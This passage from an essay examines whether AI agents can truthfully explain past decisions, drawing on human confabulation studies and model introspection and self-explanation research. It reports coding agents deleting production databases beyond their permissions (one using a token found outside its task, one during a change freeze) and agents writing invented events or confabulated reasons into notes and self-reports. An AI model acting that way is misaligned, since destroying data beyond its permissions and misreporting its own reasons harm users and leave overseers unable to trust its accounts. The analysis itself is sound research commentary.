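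Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found some contrary evidence. When they gave their model a list of nine concepts, its internal activity often pointed to the right one. It did so in 99.9 per cent of cases for "programming", but never for "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald reply that this shows only that the effects of the injection persist, and that a model can carry such effects without recognising them. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. Likewise, the purchasing agent's concern about B's deliveries may still be in the cache at 9.10, and still influence what the agent writes, without the agent being able to identify that concern as the reason for the rejection.

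Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that models detect interference with their internal states at all. They added a condition that left the model's activity unchanged but included a statement in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injection in this condition too. Models still failed to separate the two cases when they had the option of saying that someone had manipulated the text. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. They don't conclude that models lack introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish the two cases.

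If the ability mainly detects oddities, it will help little with ordinary decisions. Nothing odd happened inside the purchasing agent on 3 March. Concern about late deliveries and concern about price are both normal for a purchasing agent, so an anomaly detector would have found nothing, whichever concern the agent had.

### Meaning to reject B, and knowing why

At 9.10, the agent may well be able to tell that it meant to reject B, but that doesn't mean it knows why. Similarly, a person can be certain that he meant to decline an invitation but unsure whether he did it because he was tired or because he disliked the host. In the "bread" experiment, the model's acceptance of the word depended on its earlier states, as a memory of an intention should, but the explanation it gave in the same reply was made up. A listener would have had no way to tell which part of the reply was made up.

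To know why it rejected B, the agent would need a trace of which consideration caused the rejection, and would have to use that trace when answering. None of these experiments tests for this. They involve a single inserted word, a choice of topic, the source of a well-known fact or a concept unrelated to any decision. A fairer test would give a model a bid that was weak on both price and delivery, establish by intervention which weakness caused the rejection, and then check whether the model named the right one. Even a correct answer might come from the model's knowledge of its general tendencies, which doesn't require a trace of the particular decision.

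The purchasing agent's session would also be much longer and messier than anything in these studies. The dialogues in *Context or Knowledge* were under 300 tokens. G. and Lindsey note that an agent's context mixes its own writing with large amounts of text from tools, retrieved documents and files, and say they do not know how self-recognition works in that setting. By the afternoon of 3 March, the agent may have read twenty more bids, some with the same vague delivery clause as B's. Even if it could still find a trace of its concern about late deliveries, it would have to tell which supplier the concern was about.

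## What does an agent say when it cannot look up its reasons?

In October, the purchasing agent can still put together a reason for the rejection from the bid, the email and the line "B rejected, delivery risk". Psychologists would call that reason a confabulation if it were false or had no real basis and the agent did not mean to deceive anyone. They have studied confabulation in healthy people since the 1970s, and language model researchers have borrowed the word.

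### Reasons a stranger could have given

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when the interviewer asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it. A survey in which 378 people judged four different nightgowns also found a preference for items on the right.

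In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then named the first detergent that came to mind. Pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of intended answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. These statements may well have been true, but they would also have been true if the students had never seen the word pairs.

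Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, using ideas they share with others in their culture, rather than by remembering how they made it. If so, a stranger given only a description of the situation should explain the decision about as well as the person who made it.

Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters had varied five details about the applicant, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated her on four qualities and estimated how much each detail had influenced each rating. People who had not seen the file estimated how such details would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

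| Quality rated | Readers' estimates and actual influence | Readers' estimates and strangers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what is supposed to count, but the strangers were just as accurate. On the other three qualities, the readers knew almost nothing about what had influenced them and made much the same mistakes as the strangers. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. If other models, given the bid and the memory file, would also answer "delivery risk", the purchasing agent's answer is no evidence that it remembers anything.

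In nearly all these experiments, people explained themselves within seconds or minutes. Nisbett and Wilson predicted, but had not shown, that explanations become more stereotyped with time, because people forget what was present at the time and may invent something that fits their theories. The prediction would fit a purchasing agent that gave the most ordinary reason for rejecting a bid 231 days earlier.

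### Explaining a choice one did not make

Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described a more extreme case in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). Surgeons had treated the epilepsy of a patient known as P.S. by cutting the main connection between the halves of his brain. After this surgery, the left half, which normally controls speech, receives only what appears to the right of where the eyes are fixed, and the right half receives only what appears to the left. The researchers showed a chicken claw to the left half and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked P.S. to pick matching pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

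The half of his brain that produced this answer had no information about the snow, but it knew about the chicken and the shovel, and it had been asked a question. The purchasing agent is in a similar position in October.

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports a similar effect in people with intact brains. The researchers showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when the researchers counted every form of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards. They were no better at noticing swaps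 between faces that looked very different.

The researchers call this choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some of the reasons must have been new, because they fitted only the new face. In the paper's example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman gives dark hair as the reason. Other people kept part of their original reason without noticing that it no longer fitted. One participant, holding a photograph of a solemn woman, said she had chosen that face for its smile.

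Embarrassment alone does not seem to explain why participants didn't mention the switch. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards confirmed that people had not just been afraid to say something odd was going on.

### How far the human evidence goes

These findings don't show that people are generally ignorant of their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, in which case people may have been right to say that something else mattered more. Shoppers may also have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Nisbett and Wilson chose their situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about them, although their own predictions were no better. Other psychologists have criticised the statistics, and one reanalysis of the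 job-application experiment found clear evidence that people had some access to their own thinking.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a mental process, when introspection should be about the process itself. One shopper might have thought the last pair of stockings more finely knit because of its position, without knowing that position had influenced her. She could still be right that she chose that pair because it seemed finer. Its position would then explain her choice without being her reason for it. *Telling Just What We Know* also objects that sceptics treat reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, as if it were introspection. In October, the purchasing agent can at best look back on its decision.

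The experiments on choice blindness involve deception, since people normally receive what they chose and have no reason to check. The explanations people give after a swap look so much like ordinary ones that a listener cannot tell true explanations from invented ones by how they sound. Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of this resemblance, on which confabulation is the norm and truthful reports are what need proof. The resemblance does not establish that, just as real banknotes are not shown to be forgeries because a good forgery looks like them.

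Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe Nisbett and Wilson's article as perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but say that no empirical research programme was continuing its work. The shop surveys showed a pattern across a group but did not show which shoppers position had influenced. The face experiment improved on this because it could show that a particular person had given a reason for a choice they had not made.

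### When an invented reason is useful

Making up reasons may still be useful. Fiery Cushman argues in "Rationalization Is Rational" (2020) that people act from habit, instinct and social norms as well as from reasoning. Those habits, instincts and norms were shaped by experience, evolution and culture, so they often contain information that people have never put into words. When people work out which beliefs and desires would have made their action sensible, and then adopt them, they can use that information in later reasoning.

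For example, a buyer may have learned from colleagues to avoid bids with vague delivery dates without thinking about why. If she later tells herself that she rejected such a bid because vague dates usually mean late deliveries, her belief about vague dates may be true, and she can use it to plan next year's stock. Cushman calls such a rationalisation a useful fiction. It is a fiction because it attributes reasoning to a process that didn't involve any.

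Cushman's argument therefore does not support the idea that rationalisations describe the past accurately. To be useful, a rationalisation must produce true beliefs and desires worth having, but its account of how the person decided can be false. Its usefulness also depends on whether a sensible process produced the action. If the purchasing agent rejected B because of a budget rule or because B's bid came last in the folder, the rejection is no evidence that B delivers late, yet the agent may carry that belief into the next tender.

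### How Claude says it adds

Language models can give wrong accounts of their own processing even when nothing is missing from the record. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic study behind the earlier example of the carrot and the rabbit, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the sum's approximate size, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one and then adding the tens.

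Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing arithmetic during training. Nisbett and Wilson thought something similar about people. The model gives the explanation it learned from its culture for that kind of question, and a stranger who knew only the sum and the answer would have given the same one.

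The explanation is still a good justification, because carrying the one proves that 36 plus 59 is 95. Similarly, the vague delivery clause may justify rejecting B even if it was not the agent's reason.

The study is limited because the researchers relied partly on a simplified replacement for the model, and because a small model from 2024 doing mental arithmetic may not be representative of a current agent comparing bids. The example is still unusually clear, because there is independent evidence of both the computation and the explanation. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread", described in the previous section, provided similar evidence that the model had invented its explanation, but there is no such evidence for most agents' explanations.

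### Notes that were false from the start

An invented explanation does more damage if the agent writes it down. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs in which an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could keep notes because the shop's full history would not have fit in its context window. On 31 March it reported discussing restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but no such person worked there. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

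When employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, the agent became alarmed and tried to contact Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting with security, which never happened, where it was supposedly told that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was human. The agent gave this explanation to staff and went back to running the shop. Anthropic said it was not entirely clear why the episode had happened or how the agent had recovered.

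A later session that had only those notes would have found a tidy explanation for very strange behaviour. People at Anthropic could tell the explanation was false because it mentioned a meeting, and the security team would have known whether that meeting took place. The line about B can't be checked this way, because it mentions nothing that another person could have witnessed. The shop episode is a single case with an older model, so we can't infer much from it about how often agents write false notes, but it shows that an agent's notes can contain an event that never happened.

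*Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines what happens when agents act on their own false notes. The study used existing logs from Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails a task writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. The main set of tasks took place in a text-based simulation of a household, and the model was GPT-3.5-turbo. In one task, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All fourteen notes it wrote were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

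To find such cases, the researchers measured how often each agent repeated itself:

repetition rate = notes that nearly copy an earlier note ÷ all notes after the first

Two notes count as near copies if they score at least 0.85 out of 1 on a standard measure of text similarity. If an agent wrote five notes and three of the last four nearly copied earlier ones, its near-copy rate would be 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. The researchers call an agent's memory frozen if this rate is 0.5 or higher. The agent's memory was frozen in 16 of the 50 household tasks in which it wrote at least one note. None of the 121 notes from those 16 tasks mentioned the right object.

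The rate measures repetition, not error, so an agent that wrote down the correct diagnosis every time would also score highly. When Dixit and colleagues ran the 16 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the model named the right object in every note but still had an average rate of 0.53. They classify a note as a confabulation if it fails to mention the target object. That test is also crude, because "I should have opened the fridge first" could be a good diagnosis without mentioning a mug.

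The best evidence that the notes did harm comes from a rerun in which the researchers wiped the agent's memory before every attempt. It solved two of the 16 tasks on the first attempt, which had taken it seven and eight attempts with its notes. It did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, and the researchers conclude that these were beyond its ability. But their results on this point are hard to reconcile, because one table lists how many attempts each task originally took to solve, in one case only two, yet counts none of them as solved.

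The researchers then used a program to find failures in the log, instead of asking the agent to diagnose itself from scratch. The program searched for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent had pointlessly repeated. It added these to the prompt, and the agent had to explain them and write a new plan. The share of notes that mentioned the right object rose from 0 to 86 per cent (134 of 156), and the average repetition rate fell from 0.64 to 0.10. Some of the increase in correct mentions may be trivial, because the new prompt also restated the task and told the agent to name the exact objects. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, only one more than with no notes.

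This method needs a log. In March, the company's software could have copied the agent's delivery query and the result into the memory file, next to whatever the agent wrote about B, but in October it has no log to copy from. A mistaken note about B would also have been less likely to be noticed in the meantime than the household agent's false notes. The household agent kept those notes even though it read a correct statement of its task before every attempt, and nothing in the purchasing agent's later work would have reminded it of the true reason for rejecting B.

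### A confession, sentence by sentence

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, according to Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given*. The agent was Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent why and published its reply on X as a confession. Most press reports repeat his account. Landymore, in *Claude Deleted a Company’s Entire Database*, notes that this account relies heavily on the agent's own diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

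Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, separately confirmed the deletion. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to call a command that deletes a storage volume. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent's reply begins by quoting a rule against guessing, in capitals and with an expletive, and adds "that's exactly what I did". A copy of the agent's instructions would show whether it had such a rule. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane says the "system rules" the agent cites are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his company's own project rules. HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* repeats this. Crane's account is reasonable evidence about the rules, though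 weaker than the exact text the model received that day.

In the next sentence, the agent claims to have guessed that deleting a staging volume, which holds a test version of the system, would affect only staging. A log could confirm the deletion and could also show that the agent had earlier called the volume "staging", but it could confirm the guess only if the agent had written it down beforehand. The agent may have believed that the deletion was limited to staging, or it may never have considered the matter. Abdelwahab allows for both possibilities when he writes that agents often don't know the difference between production and staging, or have a wrong idea of it. The agent had also just quoted a rule against guessing, so it may have taken the word "guess" from there and could easily have described any mistake that way.

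The agent then says it did not verify its assumption, check whether the volume was shared between environments, or read Railway's documentation. A complete log could confirm that it made none of these checks before the deletion. These admissions are probably the most reliable part of the reply, but they explain little, because an agent can skip a check for many reasons.

The agent then cites a rule against running destructive or irreversible commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user requests them. The instructions would show whether this rule was in force, but not that the agent broke it, since the call to Railway was not a git command. The agent argues that deleting a database volume is far worse than the example in the rule. Most people would agree, but a log could not confirm this because it is an interpretation of the rule.

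"You never asked me to delete anything" is a claim about the user's messages, so it could be checked against a log. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misinterpreted an instruction to "clean up unused resources", but the circulating copy of Crane's post doesn't include that instruction and describes only a routine task. If someone did give that instruction, the agent's statement would be true only in the narrow sense that the quoted words don't mention deletion.

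The agent then says it decided by itself to delete the volume to fix a credential mismatch, a problem with its login details. A log could show that the deletion followed the mismatch, but the purpose is an inference unless the agent stated it at the time. Crane and Abdelwahab give much the same purpose in their accounts, but neither cites other evidence for it. The three accounts may therefore agree because these two rely on the agent's words.

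The reply ends with "I violated every principle I was given" and four examples. Anyone with the full instructions could check that claim. It is probably an exaggeration, because a coding agent's instructions usually cover much more than deletion. Three of the examples repeat earlier admissions. The fourth, "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it", is another claim about the agent's state at the time, and a log could at most contain indirect evidence for it.

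The published confession also doesn't mention the access token that the agent needed to make that call. Crane says the agent went looking for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. When critics suggested that he had given the agent too much access, he replied that it had found the access itself, as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reports. A reader who treated the confession as a full account would not learn about the search for the token, which a security investigator would probably ask about first.

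Business Today remarks that the agent surprisingly "did not hallucinate", but does not say how anyone checked this. The agent probably still had much of the session in its context window, so it may have reported its actions accurately, but it may also have invented its reasons. Its self-blame is not evidence of accuracy either, because people who have broken something at work often write such apologies, and a model trained on their writing can produce one whatever caused the mistake.

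In an earlier case, from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives during a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent admitted to running unauthorised commands and said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. A log could confirm the freeze and the empty results, but not the panic, which is the explanation people would expect from an employee who saw empty results and then did something rash.

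### Two histories of one line

The purchasing agent's note, "B rejected, delivery risk", could be all that is left of its original reason. Suppose that on 3 March the agent read B's bid and rejected it because it gave no delivery date. When the software warned the agent that its context was filling up, it saved the outcome and the reason in that note. The note would then be short but accurate.

Suppose instead that the agent rejected B over price on 3 March and saved only "B rejected". In June, someone asked it to tidy the memory file and add missing reasons. Its original reasoning was no longer in its context, so it opened B's bid, saw the vague delivery clause and added "delivery risk". The agent did not intend to mislead anyone, but the file now contains the same line it would if the agent had rejected B over delivery risk.

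The face experiment suggests one way to tell them apart. When a participant mentioned a smile that was missing from the photograph in her hand, researchers could recognise it as a remnant of her original choice. Similarly, the agent's explanation of the rejection would be more convincing if it included something the agent could not have found in the documents available later. "Delivery risk" does not, because anyone can get it from the bid. The line "B rejected, four of twenty late" would at least show that its author had seen B's delivery history, though perhaps not until June.

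An old backup of the memory file would be more useful. If a copy from 4 March contained the whole line, the agent could not have added the reason in June. It could still have invented the reason within minutes of the rejection, as Claude did when it explained its addition. If the agent saves its answer of 20 October, the memory file will contain two entries that give delivery as the reason, and in a December session the agent may take the second as confirmation of the first.

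## Can an explanation be right without any memory of the decision?

A buyer with twenty years' experience may have forgotten a bid she turned down last spring and still say, "It'll have been the delivery terms. It usually is." She knows how she tends to decide, so she may well be right. The purchasing agent could be in a similar position on 20 October. Even if someone had deleted the line "B rejected, delivery risk" along with the log, the agent might still know that it weighs delivery heavily, and it could see that the delivery clause in B's bid was vague.

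To know what happened on an occasion, one needs something that has lasted from it, such as a record or a memory. But a disposition, or standing tendency, may still be there to examine. If the company has kept the same model and instructions, whatever made the agent cautious about delivery in March should make it cautious in October, even though the log has expired. The agent's answer still depends on how well it knows its own tendencies, and even a tendency it knows well may not have decided this case.

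### Macbeth's taste in condos

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models can say how heavily they weigh different considerations. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which means that they gave the finished models further training on new examples. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth was always choosing between condos, for instance, and Thor between refrigerators. The two options in each choice differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

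score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*₅*a*₅

Here *w*₁ is the weight of the first attribute and *a*₁ is the option's rating on it. A buyer who gave punctuality a weight of 80 and low price a weight of 20 would give a score of 78 to a bid rated 0.9 for punctuality and 0.3 for low price. A cheaper but less punctual bid, rated 0.4 for punctuality and 1.0 for low price, would score 52.

The models saw 50 choices by each character but never the weights behind them. The researchers then had the models make new choices, calculated the weights that best explained those choices, and asked the models in separate sessions how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the calculated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For the original models, without fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. Common sense would not have helped the models guess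 the weights, because a character such as Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

No session contained both a choice and a report, so the models could not infer their preferences by rereading their choices. The October agent is in much the same situation. But at a correlation of 0.54, the reports account for less than a third of the variation in the weights. An agent with that accuracy could easily say that delivery mattered more to it than price when the opposite was true.

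Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the 0.80 they cite as the best result for people. Training also improved the models' reports about preferences that nobody had deliberately given them, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The purchasing agent's caution about late deliveries is probably a preference of this kind. Common sense could more easily explain accurate reports about these preferences, because a model's ordinary preferences are likely to resemble what anyone would guess.

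The researchers do not claim that the models introspected. Fine-tuning a model to choose like Macbeth may also have taught it to describe Macbeth's tastes correctly without introspection. This does not matter much for the question about B. A man who knows he is stubborn because his family keeps telling him so is still right about it. How he learned it matters more if he claims to know it better than his family does.

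### Better than a stranger?

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own mental states if they can know them in a way that others can't. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. You can tell that you are hungry without observing your behaviour, while other people have to go by what you say or how you look. For a language model, the test is whether it knows more about itself than another model with the same outside evidence knows about it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed this standard for people.

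Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, ran this test on predictions of behaviour. They asked models to predict features of their own answers to a prompt, such as whether the answer would be an even number or what its second letter would be. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B then predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o is the more capable model. When further training changed a model's behaviour, its predictions shifted towards the new behaviour.

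The models were still not very good at it. Before training, they did about as well as they would have by always giving the most common answer. Training on 30,000 examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The models also struggled to predict features of longer outputs, such as stories.

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict itself by silently working out its answer and then reporting some feature of it. If the purchasing agent did this in October, it would read B's bid, decide to reject it and report that it would reject B. That would be a new decision, made without the log, and the report would give the outcome without the reason. Plunkett and colleagues make the same criticism, which is partly why they asked for weights instead of predictions.

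*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. Models differ in their training data and in how they learn, so one model may predict another badly just because the two are different. In that case, a model's advantage in predicting itself would not require introspection. The paper's own experiments used no fine-tuning. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the experiments compared models' stated judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities the models assigned to sentences. A model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

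Sampling temperature is a similar case. Comșa and Shanahan accepted a model's correct inference of its own temperature as a minimal example of introspection. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes results in which a different model, given the same prompt and output, inferred the temperature just as accurately.

*Agentic Large Language Models* calls the evidence on privileged access mixed. The positive and negative results are compatible, since Binder and colleagues trained their models for the task and tested different abilities. The results suggest that we shouldn't assume an ordinary purchasing agent has special knowledge of itself just because some models can acquire it.

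### Explanations that help an observer

Buyers and suppliers usually ask for an explanation in words rather than numerical weights. A good explanation should help them work out what the agent would do with a slightly different bid. Researchers call this simulatability, because the listener uses the explanation to simulate the model. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used it to test 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

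In one of their tasks, a model read a description of a patient, predicted whether he had heart disease and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the description and the answer, along with a description of a similar patient who differed in at most two features. It then predicted the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The other tasks concerned diabetes, the recurrence of breast cancer, income, bank marketing, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of the seven datasets and averaged the results over five predictors. For every task except the dilemmas, the similar cases were existing records from the dataset, which avoids the implausible patients that automatic editing can create, such as a woman in her thirties who went through the menopause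 after 40.

An explanation can't help much if the predictor is already nearly always right, so Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement it achieved:

normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose an observer correctly predicts the purchasing agent's decision for 70 per cent of bids, and for 79 per cent after reading the agent's explanations. The explanations have removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 0.30. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean the explanations made the observer's predictions less accurate.

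The gain was positive for all 18 models and ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The table lists six of these models. Its last column shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | All predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 0.36 | 7.4% |
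| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 0.35 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 0.35 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 0.28 | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 0.28 | 7.8% |

Some of the gain reflects the predictors' weaknesses. Without an explanation, they too often predicted that the small difference between the two cases would change the answer. When the answer stayed the same, Qwen3-32B made this mistake in 38.8 per cent of cases without the explanation and 20.4 per cent with it. The two strongest predictors improved by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others, so a model's explanation of itself is less useful to an observer who already predicts well.

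The measure also gives high scores to explanations that misdescribe what happened inside the model. Claude said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the one, which is not how it computed the sum, but an observer who believed it would predict Claude's answers to similar sums very well. Simulatability shows whether an explanation captures a pattern in a model's decisions, which is what someone needs to learn its dispositions, but it doesn't show what caused any one decision.

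### Another model's explanation

Mayne and colleagues checked whether any sensible explanation would have helped the predictors, regardless of which model wrote it, by replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families. The difference was largest for GPT-5 models, where the gain was 0.36 with their own explanations and 0.32 with other models', and smallest for Gemma 3, where it was 0.35 and 0.33.

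One example involved a woman in a low-paid, entry-level sales job who had been at her company for less than three years. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that she would soon leave. GPT-5.2 mainly cited her short time at the company, while Claude cited her low pay and junior position given her age and education. The researchers then presented a similar woman who had a postgraduate education and had been at her company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that this woman would stay and Claude predicted that she would leave, as their explanations had implied. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer when they were given that model's explanation, but got it wrong when they were given the other model's explanation.

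This is evidence that models' explanations contain information about the models themselves. Some of that information may come from the reasoning a model wrote before answering, which other models did not see. But the Gemma models don't write such reasoning and still had a small advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also kept their advantage with reasoning turned off.

But the advantage is small. On average, another model's explanation provided 88 to 95 per cent of the gain that a model's own explanation did. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's findings, since most of what the models said about their decisions was what a well-informed stranger would have said. If the purchasing agent cites delivery in October, the answer may be useful to a supplier mainly because delivery is a common reason for rejecting bids.

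These results also don't show that the advantage would last until October. The models gave the answer and the explanation together, in random order, with the whole case in front of them. Even the small amount of self-knowledge the researchers found may have depended on this setup, for instance because a model could draw on cached traces of its decision. Most research on self-explanation has the same limitation.

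### A principle that lasted one question

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors are wrong after reading it. The rate was around 15 per cent for the smallest models and about 6 to 9 per cent for the leading ones they list. The predictors may have got some of these cases wrong even without the explanation, so the rate does not show that the explanation always caused the errors.

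GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice in one dilemma was clearly wrong. A self-driving car could continue straight ahead and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 should have continued again by that principle, but it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

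The first explanation states a respectable principle that fits the choice. Only the second case shows that the first choice was not based on this principle, or at least not on it alone.

The dilemmas produced the lowest average gain of any dataset, 0.06, compared with 0.43 for diabetes. On the dilemmas, explanations from Gemma 3 12B made predictors worse, with a gain of −0.30. In the income task, explanations were more misleading when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, which suggests that the models weren't hiding their use of sensitive characteristics. Mayne and colleagues think this pattern mostly reflects how hard it is to put complicated judgements into words.

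Some decisions also vary by chance. The researchers calculated how well a predictor could do if it always knew a model's most likely answer. For Qwen3-32B, the maximum gain was 0.78, and it achieved 0.36, so chance explains some of the shortfall but not most of it. The researchers also say that a perfectly faithful model should mention this uncertainty in its explanation, and that they never saw a model do so. If a purchasing agent would reject B's bid seven times out of ten, "I reject bids like this" overstates its tendency to reject such bids.

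### What would have changed the answer

An agent can also explain a decision by saying what would have changed it. "I'd have accepted B if it had guaranteed a delivery date" is more definite than "delivery risk", and easier to test. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify texts, such as film reviews as positive or negative. Each model was then asked to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its own classification, and to classify the edited text.

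Larger models did much better. The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, and the small models often failed to change their own answers. Even a successful edit is weak evidence of self-knowledge, because anyone who can write a negative film review can probably make a model call a review negative. Finding the smallest change that would do it is harder.

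When the researchers asked a model to identify the main reasons for its classification before editing those parts of the text, the edits became smaller and closer to what people had marked as important. But they changed the model's answer less often, so the explanations worked less well even though they looked better. In 12 of 20 settings, the models did best when the original classification was still in the conversation, which the purchasing agent can't have in October.

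Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested a case closer to that of supplier B, although his candidates were possible answers to factual questions. A model read a short profile of each candidate, chose one, and said which other candidate it had ruled out and what was missing from that candidate's profile. Rastogi then supplied the missing fact and asked again.

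One question was which of two films had the director who died later. Llama 3.1 8B's stated reason for ruling out a third film, *The Hole in the Wall*, was that its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length, or when he added either kind of sentence to a candidate the model had not mentioned. In this instance, the model's stated reason seems to have affected its choice.

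The overall results were less clear. In the first of three sets of tests, which used three small models, Rastogi looked at cases where only one of the two sentences changed the model's choice. The missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant sentence. But this difference was not statistically significant in the second set, which used other models, or in the third, which used more candidates. The most robust finding was that even an irrelevant sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the rejected candidate the model had named than when he added it to one the model hadn't mentioned. So if the purchasing agent accepted B's bid after someone added a delivery date, it might also have accepted the bid after someone added a line about B's new offices.

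Anyone with the profile could also see that about 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false, because the profile contained what the model said was missing. B's bid still exists, so the company can at least check whether the delivery clause is as vague as the agent says.

### Whether the tests are fair

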